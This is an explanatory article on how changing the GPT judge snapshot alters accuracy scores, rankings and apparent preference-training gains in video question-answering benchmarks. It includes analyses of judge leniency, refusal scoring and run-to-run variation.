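Parsing errors could lower a score if the script counted unreadable replies from the judge as wrong. If such errors affected right and wrong answers equally, the script would have had to fail to parse about 5% of replies on MSVD-QA and 16% on MSRVTT-QA to bring the 0613 results down to the published ones. For 0301, the figures would be 17% and 31%. Losses that large should have been hard to miss, and they would widen the 0613 mismatch on TGIF-QA, where the published score is already higher than the 0613 result.

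The remaining possibility is that the generated answers differed, since the later scorers all ran the model again instead of marking the original 2023 answers. In Wu's tests with 0613, giving Video-ChatGPT 4 frames instead of 100 changed its MSVD-QA accuracy by 0.7 points, and replacing its trained weights with the ones it had started from changed it by another 1.0 to 1.4. Those effects are small, but sampling settings can have a larger one. Zhang and colleagues' SFT model lost more than 14 points on another test when it sampled its answers at a temperature of 1.0. Different generation settings for each dataset could lower the MSRVTT-QA score and raise the TGIF-QA score, which a change of judge alone would be unlikely to do. This seems the most likely explanation, perhaps in combination with a different judge snapshot, but confirming it would require the original answer files and a judge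 that OpenAI no longer offers.

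## Do rankings and gains from preference training survive a change of judge?

Rankings mostly survive a change of judge, while gains from preference training keep their direction but vary in size. When Zhang and colleagues scored seven video models with three snapshots of the judge, the order by average accuracy was the same each time, and the DPO version of LLaVA-Hound beat the SFT version on every test set. But DPO's gain varied by up to 4.4 points on a single test set. Later papers on preference training still use these 2024 figures as baselines.

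### How stable the ranking is

The order by average accuracy, from best to worst, is LLaVA-Hound-DPO, LLaVA-Hound-SFT, LLaMA-VID-13B, LLaMA-VID-7B, Video-LLaVA, Video-ChatGPT and Chat-UniVi. Zhang and colleagues call the ranking "relatively stable", and the averages support that description. Some margins are small, though. LLaMA-VID-7B leads Video-LLaVA by 0.15 points under 0301, 0.49 under 0613 and 0.21 under 1106.

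Rankings also reverse on individual test sets, which the averages don't show. On MSRVTT-QA, LLaVA-Hound-SFT scores higher than three older models under two judge snapshots but lower than all of them under the third.

| LLaVA-Hound-SFT's lead on MSRVTT-QA over | 0301 | 0613 | 1106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-VID-13B | +0.22 | −1.09 | +0.97 |
| Video-LLaVA | +0.56 | −0.24 | +1.43 |
| Video-ChatGPT | +2.18 | −0.17 | +2.04 |

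The SFT model comes second under 0301 and 1106 but ties for fifth under 0613. The change in its score relative to LLaMA-VID-13B between 0613 and 1106 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if every verdict were a coin toss, the gap between two models over 73,000 questions would have a standard deviation of only about 0.26 points. However, the 0.22-point lead under 0301 could easily be noise.

The ranking of Chat-UniVi and Video-ChatGPT also changes with the judge version. Chat-UniVi scores higher on both MSVD-QA and TGIF-QA under 0301, but lower on TGIF-QA under 0613 and on MSVD-QA under 1106.

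Comparing seven models pairwise on three test sets gives 63 comparisons, and the leader changes with the judge snapshot in six of them. In those six, the two models were never more than 2.2 points apart under any of the three snapshots, so any larger lead under one judge held under the other two. This is only a rough guide, since it comes from seven models and doesn't cover the 0125 snapshot.

Wu reports that FreeVA outperforms Video-LLaVA under the 0613 snapshot. With models of the same size, FreeVA's score differs from Video-LLaVA's by +0.5 points on MSVD-QA, −0.7 on MSRVTT-QA and +8.4 on ActivityNet-QA. The first two differences are small enough for another snapshot to reverse, but the ActivityNet-QA lead is far larger than any that reversed between snapshots.

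Switching from accuracy to mean score can change a model's rank more than switching snapshots does. By mean score, LLaVA-Hound-SFT is sixth of seven on MSRVTT-QA under every snapshot. On MSVD-QA it is always second by accuracy, but fourth, fifth or joint third by mean score, depending on the snapshot. Only the DPO model is unaffected, ranking first by both measures on all three test sets under all three snapshots.

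### How much DPO adds

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy DPO adds to the SFT model when the same snapshot scores both.

| Snapshot | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | TGIF-QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 | 2.85 | 8.25 | 10.50 | 7.20 |
| 0613 | 5.03 | 11.42 | 7.87 | 8.10 |
| 1106 | 4.96 | 12.62 | 11.97 | 9.85 |

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 8.1 points because they chose judge version 0613 for their main results. With 1106, they would have reported almost 10 points for the same two models. A 10-point gain under 1106 in one paper and an 8-point gain under 0613 in another therefore don't show that the first paper's training method is better.

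Part of the variation comes from how much room each judge leaves for improvement. Under 0301, the SFT model already scores 85.65% on MSVD-QA, so no training method could add more than 14.35 points. Dividing the gain by the available room gives the net share of errors that DPO removed:

$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{A_{\text{DPO}} - A_{\text{SFT}}}{100 - A_{\text{SFT}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy in percent. On MSVD-QA, this brings 0301 and 0613 almost into line, at 20% and 21%. On TGIF-QA the two judges still disagree, at 30% and 17%. Using the average accuracies, the shares are 29% under 0301, 22% under 0613 and 31% under 1106. The smallest gain is now under 0613 instead of 0301, so a lenient judge's lack of headroom can't be the whole explanation.

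Mean score gives yet another order. DPO raises it by an average of 0.16 under 0301, 0.24 under 0613 and 0.20 under 1106.

### Comparing scores from different judges

These differences are modest compared with the effect of scoring the two models with different snapshots. Switching the judge from 0613 to 0301 raises Video-LLaVA's average by 11.3 points, which is more than DPO adds under any of the three judges. Video-LLaVA scored by 0301 (71.02%) therefore comes out slightly above LLaVA-Hound-DPO scored by 0613 (70.75%). When the same snapshot scores both, the DPO model leads by at least 11 points.

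The next table shows the apparent effect of DPO on average accuracy for every combination of judges. Only the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, compares scores from the same judge.

| | DPO model scored by 0301 | DPO model scored by 0613 | DPO model scored by 1106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model scored by 0301 | +7.20 | −4.08 | +2.78 |
| SFT model scored by 0613 | +19.38 | +8.10 | +14.96 |
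| SFT model scored by 1106 | +14.27 | +2.99 | +9.85 |

Depending on the combination, the same training appears to cost 4 points or add 19.

### A published case: VaQuitA and Video-LLaVA

In Wu's results table, VaQuitA appears to beat Video-LLaVA by 3.9 points on MSVD-QA (74.6% against 70.7%), 9.4 on MSRVTT-QA and 3.5 on ActivityNet-QA. But *VaQuitA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports using the March version of GPT-3.5 on Azure, 0301, while *Video-LLaVA* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gives only the model alias, which probably meant 0613 at the time. Switching the judge from 0613 to 0301 raised FreeVA's accuracy by 10.6, 14.4 and 4.6 points on the same three test sets. Each shift is larger than VaQuitA's lead on that test set, so the difference in judge alone could have produced the lead.

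Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they scored Video-LLaVA and Video-ChatGPT with the 0301 judge, both beat VaQuitA's published scores. Video-LLaVA led by 6.8 points on MSVD-QA and 4.7 on MSRVTT-QA, and Video-ChatGPT led by 4.0 and 3.1. Wang and colleagues had reported that VaQuitA beat Video-ChatGPT by 9.7 and 19.3 points, using the Video-ChatGPT scores from its original paper.

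VaQuitA's 3.9-point lead on MSVD-QA is no evidence that it is the better model, and it scores lower where the same judge snapshot graded both models. That doesn't prove VaQuitA is weaker, because nobody has published a side-by-side run of the two models and the scoring set-ups may have differed in other ways. For instance, Azure's content filter can remove items. When Zhang and colleagues sent answers about 600 videos to GPT-4V through Azure, they got complete results for only 490.

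The comparison with BT-Adapter, the strongest baseline in the *VaQuitA* paper, has the same weakness. BT-Adapter's scores date from September 2023, when 0613 was the default. VaQuitA leads by 7.6 points on MSVD-QA, 17.4 on MSRVTT-QA and 2.7 on ActivityNet-QA. Only the MSRVTT-QA lead is larger than FreeVA's shift between the two judges, and even that finding depends on which BT-Adapter score is right. Wang and colleagues list 51.2% on MSRVTT-QA, while Wu lists 57.0%, which would cut the lead to 11.6 points.

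The paper's ablations are more trustworthy, because the same judge presumably scored all of them. Removing the module that aligns video features with the question lowers accuracy on MSVD-QA from 74.4% to 64.5%.

### When the same judge supplies the training data and the test scores

Scoring every model with one snapshot doesn't make the comparison fair if that snapshot's ratings were used to train one of the models. Zhang and colleagues' caption-based benchmark has this problem. They chose the 0301 snapshot as the judge because it had rated the answers for DPO training, and they kept the same prompt and pass mark of 3. DPO therefore pushed the model toward answers that this judge would pass when given this prompt.

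On this benchmark, the DPO model beats the SFT model by between 6.65 and 13.82 points across seven sets of videos. The mean ratings suggest that part of the gain comes from answers that only just pass. For whole-number ratings $s$ from 1 to 5,

$$\text{mean rating} = 1 + P(s \ge 2) + P(s \ge 3) + P(s \ge 4) + P(s \ge 5),$$

where $P$ is the share of answers that reach each level. On the MSVD-QA videos, accuracy rose by 6.65 points, which means that $P(s \ge 3)$ rose by 0.0665. That alone should have raised the mean rating by about 0.07, but it rose by only 0.03, from 3.09 to 3.12. At least one of the other shares must have fallen. The likeliest explanation is that fewer answers got a 4 or a 5. The TGIF-QA videos show the same pattern, with 7.87 points more accuracy and only 0.05 more in mean rating.

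The training method could explain this. According to the paper's text, the team chose the preferred answer at random from those rated 3 or more, so a 3 was as good as a 5. (A diagram in the 2025 version by Zhang and colleagues instead pairs the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one.)

There is some evidence that the DPO model learned more than 0301's quirks. It also gains under 0613 and 1106, neither of which rated the training answers. On the standard test sets, its average gain in accuracy is smallest under 0301, but it should have been largest there if the model had mainly learned that snapshot's quirks. However, the three snapshots belong to one series and may share some preferences.

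Zhang and colleagues also checked the caption-based ratings against ratings from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that was given the video frames. Excluding ties, the two sets of ratings favored the same answer in 286 of 393 pairs (73%), well above the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-4V had also written the captions, so the two sets aren't fully independent.

Zhang and colleagues kept 0301 as the benchmark's judge in the 2025 version but made weaker claims about the results. They now recommend the benchmark only for developing and tuning models, followed by human evaluation. One reason is that the captions contain errors. Human annotators found 21 inaccurate items and 12 omissions in a sample of 75 videos. The new abstract doesn't mention hallucination, which the 2024 abstract presented as a central difficulty.

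The team also says it picked its best model on this benchmark before running the public tests. That avoids tuning on the public test data, but it means the 0301 judge influenced the choice of model as well as its training.

The 2025 version adds results on NExT-QA, a test about why actions happen and in what order. DPO raises accuracy there from 60.60% to 74.27%. This 13.7-point gain is larger than any on the three older test sets, but it comes from a single judge snapshot.

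### Preference-training papers from 2025 and 2026

Later work has reused the old scores. In *VistaDPO*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended DPO with preferences about particular moments and objects in a video, applied the method to Video-LLaVA, and compared the result with LLaVA-Hound-DPO. The main text doesn't name the judge. The scores it gives for LLaVA-Hound-DPO match the 0613 figures from 2024 to the last printed digit, so they were almost certainly copied.

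| Model and source of the score | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | TGIF-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VistaDPO, as published | 85.3% | 76.9% | 74.1% |
| LLaVA-Hound-DPO, as listed by Huang and colleagues | 80.7% | 70.2% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-Hound-DPO under 1106 | 86.05% | 76.75% | 70.02% |
| LLaVA-Hound-DPO under 0301 | 88.50% | 82.10% | 75.48% |

VistaDPO came out in April 2025, seven months after OpenAI shut down 0613. If it used a later snapshot for scoring, some of its lead over LLaVA-Hound-DPO comes from the judge. Under 1106, for example, VistaDPO would trail LLaVA-Hound-DPO by 0.8 points on MSVD-QA and lead it by 0.2 on MSRVTT-QA and 4.1 on TGIF-QA.

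The gain over plain Video-LLaVA has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues report 48.4% for Video-LLaVA on TGIF-QA, which again matches the 0613 figure, so VistaDPO appears to add 25.7 points. But Lin and colleagues had published 70.0% for the same model, which would reduce the gain to 4.1 points. The judge's version can't explain the gap between the two baselines, because Video-LLaVA scored no higher than 58.34% under any of the three snapshots.

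Huang and colleagues also applied both training methods to PLLaVA, another video model, and this comparison is probably sounder. The 2024 paper has no PLLaVA results to copy, so they presumably scored both versions themselves. VistaDPO leads by 4.1 points on MSVD-QA, 7.1 on MSRVTT-QA, and 4.4 on both TGIF-QA and ActivityNet-QA.

They also tested for hallucination more directly, and the results were less favorable to LLaVA-Hound-DPO. On VideoHallucer, it scored 29.5% overall, up from 17.8% for Video-LLaVA. On EventHallusion's yes/no questions, which a script can mark without a GPT judge, it scored 33.3%, down from 45.9%. VistaDPO scored higher than both models on both tests, with 54.3% and 67.2%. These results come from a team promoting a rival method, and they don't isolate the effect of DPO, because LLaVA-Hound-DPO also had extra caption training and fine-tuning that Video-LLaVA lacked.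 Even so, they support the earlier warning against reading higher accuracy as less hallucination.

Other preference-training work relies less on the GPT-scored test sets. *PaMi-VDPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 5.3% improvement on VideoHallucer as its main result and uses TempCompass, NExT-QA and Video-MME to check general ability.

*Beyond Binary Preferences*, a September 2026 paper on describing limb movements, still includes the five-aspect test from Video-ChatGPT. It also reports that preference training raised accuracy by 0.69 to 1.25 points on Video-MME, whose multiple-choice questions need no GPT judge. On MSRVTT-QA, a change of judge snapshot was enough to reverse leads of that size.

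## Why do two judges mark the same answer differently?

Two judges can disagree about an answer because one requires a closer match with the reference answer, or because they interpret the answer itself differently. A difference in strictness changes only the marks of borderline answers, while a difference in interpretation can change any mark. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 gave a stock refusal 4.4 out of 5 for correctness, while GPT-4 scored it close to zero.

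### A simple model of leniency

Suppose a judge estimates how well a reply matches the reference answer, as a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and marks the reply correct if $m$ is above a cutoff $c$. Real judges may not work this way. In the made-up example below, the question is "What is the woman slicing?" and the reference answer is "onion".

| Reply | Perceived match $m$ | Lenient judge ($c = 0.4$) | Strict judge ($c = 0.6$) |
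|---|---|---|---|
| An onion. | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| A red onion, on a wooden board. | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| Some kind of vegetable. | 0.55 | yes | no |
| A shallot. | 0.50 | yes | no |
| A tomato. | 0.10 | no | no |

The judges disagree only about the vegetable and the shallot, which fall between the two cutoffs. In general, raising the cutoff from $c_1$ to $c_2$ lowers accuracy, in percentage points, by

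$$100 \times \text{share of answers with } c_1 < m \le c_2.$$

The drop therefore depends on the video model as well as the judge. Suppose models A and B each write ten replies. A has five clear matches, four borderline replies and one that is plainly wrong, while B has seven clear matches, one borderline reply and two that are plainly wrong. The lenient judge gives A 90% and B 80%, but the strict judge gives A 50% and B 70%, so the ranking reverses even though the replies are the same.

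A single cutoff, however, can't explain why FreeVA's accuracy rose on two test sets and fell on a third when the judge changed from 0613 to 0125. The new judge must have been stricter about some kinds of question than others, or have rated some matches differently.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates these two possibilities. It calls the cutoff the criterion, and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones sensitivity. Let $\pi$ be the share of a video model's answers that really are right, $H$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $F$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

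$$\text{reported accuracy} = 100\,[\pi H + (1-\pi)F].$$

If $H$ and $F$ are the same for two video models, the gap between their reported accuracies is

$$100\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(H - F).$$

A judge with poor sensitivity has a small $H - F$, which shrinks the measured gap between good and bad models. For example, a true gap of 20 points appears as 10 when $H = 0.95$ and $F = 0.45$, and as 16 when $H = 0.90$ and $F = 0.10$.

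### How well does the model fit real judges?

The snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo differed greatly in how readily they answered "yes", even on a task unrelated to video. In *On Sarcasm Detection with OpenAI GPT-based Models*, Gole, Nwadiugwu and Miranskyy (2023) gave three of them 3,406 Reddit comments, half of them sarcastic, and asked whether each was sarcastic. The published scores imply that 0301 answered "yes" to about 68% of the comments and 1106 to about 59%, while 0613 almost never did. The order from most to least lenient matches that in the video experiment by Zhang and colleagues. That may be a coincidence, since even the best of the three was right only 59% of the time.

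Short factual answers are a closer comparison. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models mark trivia answers against short reference answers. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were incomplete or too vague, such as "some kind of vegetable". For Llama-3 70B, an open-weight model, the figures were 97% and 23%.

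Thakur and colleagues also estimated leniency by assuming that a judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise answers "correct" with probability $P_+$. In the notation above, $P_c$ equals $H - F$. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B both had a $P_c$ of 0.87, but their $P_+$ values were 0.69 and 0.90. Under this assumption, Llama-3 would report accuracies 2.7 points higher on any set of answers, although the two judges are equally good at telling right from wrong. The older Llama-2 70B had a $P_c$ of 0.66, so it would report a 10-point gap between two models as 6.6 points.

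Newer judges make fewer mistakes but still differ in leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models 600 answers to difficult exam questions, along with the correct answers. They varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning to create 60 judge set-ups, which were right 96.5% of the time on average. All 60 agreed on 429 of the answers. Two set-ups that differed only in the model disagreed on 4.1% of all answers, but on 36.5% of the 47 most ambiguous ones. Some of that gap follows from how they defined an ambiguous answer, which was one on which the set-ups often disagreed.

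Judges can err in opposite directions. On 124 answers where at least 90% of the set-ups, but not all, agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss 120b erred only by rejecting right ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash may be lenient partly because another Gemini model wrote the answers. A team that follows OpenAI's advice to replace gpt-3.5-turbo with GPT-5.6 Terra may get a stricter judge.

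The prompt also affects the cutoff. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff replaced a minimal prompt with a long, detailed one, wrongly accepted answers fell from 81% of all errors to 52%, with little change in overall accuracy. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar effect when language models identified AI-written texts. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the cutoff by an average of 1.19 standard-deviation units and sensitivity by only 0.14. Two papers that use the same model snapshot with different prompts may therefore apply different cutoffs.

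Other results fit the threshold model less well. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four judges labeled items safe or unsafe under a strict rubric and then a looser one. Nearly all the changed labels went from unsafe to safe, as expected with a lower cutoff, and ambiguous items changed more often than clear ones. But 30% to 68% of the clear items also changed, so either the new rubric moved the cutoff a long way or people and judges differ about which items are clear.

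*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared twelve judges on 977 Portuguese student essays marked from 0 to 1,000. The judges' average marks differed by up to 219 points, although their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points, which looks like a change in strictness. Four of the five version changes in the study also altered how well the judge agreed with the human marks. A new version can therefore change both how strictly a judge marks and which answers it marks higher.

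### Five judges on MMBench-Video

The clearest evidence on video answers comes from *MMBench-Video* (Fang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,998 questions about 609 YouTube clips and reference answers that average 8.4 words. The judge rates each reply's similarity in meaning to the reference answer as 0 (entirely incorrect), 1 (largely incorrect), 2 (largely correct) or 3 (entirely correct).

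Fang and colleagues had five judges rate the answers of two video models, Video-LLaVA and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last column gives GPT-4o's lead.

| Judge | Video-LLaVA | GPT-4o | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | 1.80 | 2.11 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | 1.05 | 1.62 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 0125 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 1.15 | 1.80 | 0.65 |

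GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 rates Video-LLaVA's typical answer as largely correct, while both versions of GPT-4 Turbo rate it as largely incorrect. GPT-4o scores higher than Video-LLaVA under every judge, but its lead is more than twice as large under the GPT-4 Turbo snapshot with the largest gap as under the GPT-3.5 snapshot with the smallest. Video-LLaVA's score is 85% of GPT-4o's under both GPT-3.5 snapshots and 56% under GPT-4 Turbo 0125.

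Fang and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 mostly gave 2s and 3s, which makes it hard to separate a good model from a poor one. A judge that is less sensitive to differences in answer quality would also make them hard to separate. GPT-4 Turbo might also favor GPT-4o because OpenAI made both, but that is probably not the main reason for the wider gap, since GPT-4o's lead falls between the two GPT-4 Turbo figures when the judge is Qwen2, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

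To see which judges were closer to human opinion, two of the paper's authors rated both models' answers to 100 randomly chosen questions. The table shows each judge's mean absolute error, the average distance between its score and the mean of the two human ratings.

| Judge | Error on Video-LLaVA | Error on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 0.98 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | 0.89 | 0.685 |
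| GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | 0.36 | 0.295 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 0125 | 0.36 | 0.255 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.320 |

GPT-3.5 was off by almost a full point on a three-point scale when it rated Video-LLaVA. A sample of 100 questions is enough to distinguish GPT-3.5 from the other judges, but not Qwen2 from GPT-4 Turbo. If the individual errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, each judge's average error would have a standard error of 0.05, which is as large as Qwen2's entire disadvantage on Video-LLaVA.

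The sample is also limited because the raters were coauthors of the paper, which doesn't report how often they disagreed. When two raters differ by one point, their mean falls halfway between two whole numbers, so a judge that gives whole numbers must differ from that mean by at least 0.5. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's error may therefore come from disagreement between the raters.

In *CineMME* (2026), a newer video test, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated 110 answers that two human experts also rated. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.758 with the mean of the experts' ratings, and the experts' ratings correlated at 0.752 with each other. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a mean of two ratings is less noisy than one, but they suggest how much agreement is realistic.

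### A refusal that outscored real answers

In *Beyond Raw Videos*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-3.5 gave high marks to refusals, a failure that no cutoff can explain. They noticed this while building EditVid-QA, a test about edited short videos such as memes and clips with visual effects. They then scored a set of answers consisting only of stock refusals, such as "Sorry, I can't help with identifying or making assumptions about content in videos".

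On the five-aspect test from Video-ChatGPT, the refusals did better under GPT-3.5 than the real answers of LLaMA-VID on every aspect except consistency.

| Answers | Judge | Correctness | Detail | Context | Temporal understanding | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | GPT-3.5 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA-VID | GPT-3.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Refusals | GPT-4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.12 |
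| LLaMA-VID | GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

On the four categories of EditVid-QA, GPT-3.5 marked 38% to 64% of the refusals correct, compared with 16% to 36% of LLaMA-VID's answers. GPT-4 marked none of the refusals correct.

GPT-3.5 must have misjudged how well a refusal matches the reference answer, because leniency alone would have led it to rate LLaMA-VID's answers at least as highly as the refusals. Thakur and colleagues saw a similar error when some judges accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question. They suggest that a judge faced with an unrelated reply may mark the reference answer instead. That could also explain GPT-3.5's scores for the refusals, but nobody has tested it.

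GPT-4 also gave the refusals some credit, scoring them 2.12 for consistency. That score makes some sense, because a model that always refuses never contradicts itself.

Refusals also inflated the scores of a real model. GPT-4V, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues used for comparison, often declined to answer. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, it scored 3.4 for temporal understanding when refusals were included and 2.1 after the team filtered out answers containing "sorry" or "apologize". LLaMA-VID's scores were the same with and without this filter.

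The paper gives examples of two other patterns in GPT-3.5's scoring but doesn't measure how often they occur. GPT-3.5 tended to favor negative answers, such as a claim that an object isn't in the video. It also sometimes took marks off for details that weren't in the reference answer, whereas GPT-4, though stricter overall, tended to rate such detailed answers highly.

### Which rankings changed?

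Xu, Zhu and colleagues also scored several video models on ActivityNet-QA with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0613, after filtering out refusals. The last two rows show their version of LLaMA-VID, which uses a different language model, Mistral, before and after they added their own training data.

| Video model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 55.4% | 43.1% | −12.3 |
| LLaMA-VID | 50.4% | 42.8% | −7.6 |
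| Video-LLaVA | 49.7% | 42.6% | −7.1 |
| Video-ChatGPT | 48.3% | 39.7% | −8.6 |
| VideoChat | 44.1% | 29.4% | −14.7 |
| LLaMA-VID on Mistral | 47.1% | 39.8% | −7.3 |
| LLaMA-VID on Mistral, with added data | 53.5% | 42.2% | −11.3 |

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the team's own model beats the original LLaMA-VID by 3.1 points. With GPT-4, it trails by 0.6, close enough to call a tie on 8,000 questions. The added training data raises the score by 6.4 points under GPT-3.5 but only 2.4 under GPT-4, so more than half of its apparent benefit depended on the judge.

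The same paper reports ranking changes on the five-aspect test, but some of those figures look wrong. VideoChat's five scores are identical under GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Video-LLaVA's differ only in consistency, by 0.1, while Video-ChatGPT's fall by 0.6 to 1.0. Someone may have copied results into the wrong rows, so a claim that Video-LLaVA overtakes other models under GPT-4 needs checking.

Similar scores from different GPT-3.5 snapshots don't mean that a different model will score the same way. FreeVA's five-aspect ratings hardly changed between GPT-3.5 snapshots, but LLaMA-VID's correctness score fell from 2.8 to 2.2 when GPT-4 became the judge.

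### What does a stronger judge correct?

GPT-4 rejected nearly all the refusals that GPT-3.5 had accepted, and GPT-4 Turbo's ratings were much closer to those of the human raters. In 2024, GPT-4 was clearly a better judge than GPT-3.5. Fang and colleagues also said that it evaluated answers fairly and without bias, but their results don't establish that.

When the judge changed from the 1106 to the 0125 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo, Video-LLaVA's score fell by 0.15 and GPT-4o's by 0.01. The larger drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the ratings were as spread out as a 0-to-3 scale allows, the difference between two averages over 1,998 questions would have a standard error of about 0.05. The drop adds up to about 300 points, and each answer can lose at most 3, so at least 100 of Video-LLaVA's answers must have received a lower mark.

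The threshold model predicts this pattern if Video-LLaVA gave more borderline answers than GPT-4o. Confirming this would require the ratings of individual answers. The human check doesn't show which snapshot was more accurate, because both had an error of 0.36 on Video-LLaVA. Only one of the five judges, Qwen2, is still available for a repeat.

Current judges also disagree. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a test about films, breaks each reference answer into separate claims and asks the judge whether a reply asserts, contradicts or omits each one. Three judges from OpenAI and Google labeled the same 27,875 claims. Agreement between each pair, measured by kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.71 and 0.78. The two judges that agreed most, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, came from the same OpenAI series.

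This kind of disagreement can still reverse a ranking. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of nonverbal social reasoning in early childhood, Qwen3-VL-32B as judge gave Keye-VL 1.5's answers an average similarity score of 1.3 and its own answers 0.9. GPT-5 gave the same answers 1.4 and 1.5, which puts Qwen3-VL ahead. Since two of the four models swap places, the paper's claim that its rankings are stable across judges is too strong.

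GPT-4 tends to reward plausible detail, and because it scores answers without access to the video, it may give a video model credit for things that were never on screen.

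## How much does a score change when the same judge is run again?

Running the same judge again on a test with thousands of questions probably changes accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point. No video paper seems to have published repeated judging of a full GPT-scored question-answering test, so this estimate comes from a short calculation and from measurements of how often judges contradict themselves on text tasks. For a test of 100 questions, the same calculation gives changes of two or three points.

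Individual verdicts can vary much more between runs than the total score does. If a judge has a 75% chance of accepting a borderline answer, two runs will give different verdicts on it 37.5% of the time. The total changes far less because switches from "yes" to "no" on some answers largely cancel switches from "no" to "yes" on others.

### Why a second run gives different marks

The most obvious cause of score changes between runs is the judge's temperature. The request printed in *MovieChat* doesn't set it, so it stays at OpenAI's default of 1. The commands in MBZUAI's scoring guide have no option for temperature or for repeated runs.

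*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how temperature affects the flip rate on text tasks, meaning how often a verdict changes when the judge is run again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even at 0, GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions. The sample is small, and gpt-3.5-turbo may have behaved differently.

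Temperature can also change the average score. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of accepting each of 800 borderline answers on ActivityNet-QA. At a temperature of 1, it accepts about 560 of them. At a temperature of 0, it always gives the more likely verdict, so it accepts all 800. Accuracy over the 8,000 questions is then about 3 points higher than at a temperature of 1. Answers that the judge is more likely to reject have the opposite effect, so the net change depends on which kind is more common.

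In *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy*, Agarwal, Moghimi and Haudek (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade student answers to three biology questions. On about 1,000 test answers per question, the model's agreement with expert marks varied by at most 0.4 points across temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. However, individual marks can change even when overall agreement stays the same. Fine-tuning may also have made the model more certain than the off-the-shelf judges used in video papers.

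Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make an API fully repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on text tasks, at temperature 0 and with the model version held constant. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2, two tests in which the judge picks the better of two replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%.

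Rounding is one possible cause. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round each intermediate result, a different order can give a slightly different sum. The difference rarely matters, but it can change the verdict when "yes" and "no" are almost tied. Ayyagari treats this as a hypothesis, along with changes in hardware and in how a model routes requests internally, and didn't test which caused the flips.

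### Replies that the script can't read

The judge is supposed to return a Python dictionary but sometimes returns something else. The evaluation script can then count the answer as wrong, drop it, or query the judge again, and each choice affects accuracy differently.

Suppose a judge would accept 70% of answers, but the script can't read 1% of its replies. If the failures are spread evenly, accuracy falls by 0.7 points when the script counts them as wrong and stays at 70% when it drops them. In the extreme case where every dropped reply was a "no", accuracy would rise to 70.7%.

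Retrying when a reply can't be parsed keeps every question in the average, but can still favour one verdict. Suppose the judge is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" to an answer, but a fifth of its "no" replies include an explanation that the script can't parse. If the script retries until it can parse the reply, the answer passes 56% of the time instead of 50%. Rerunning the whole evaluation won't reveal this error, because it biases every run in the same direction.

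In one of Ayyagari's pilot experiments, the script couldn't parse about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts when it had to find them in ordinary text. Ayyagari then used an API feature that restricts the reply to a fixed format. The Video-ChatGPT protocol instead relies on a written instruction to set the format, so its results depend partly on how well each judge follows that instruction and on how the script handles replies it can't parse.

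### Marking the same answers or generating new ones

If the video model samples its words at random, rerunning the whole evaluation can also change its answers, so the spread between runs combines noise from the video model and the judge. Scoring the same saved answers several times measures the judge's variation alone.

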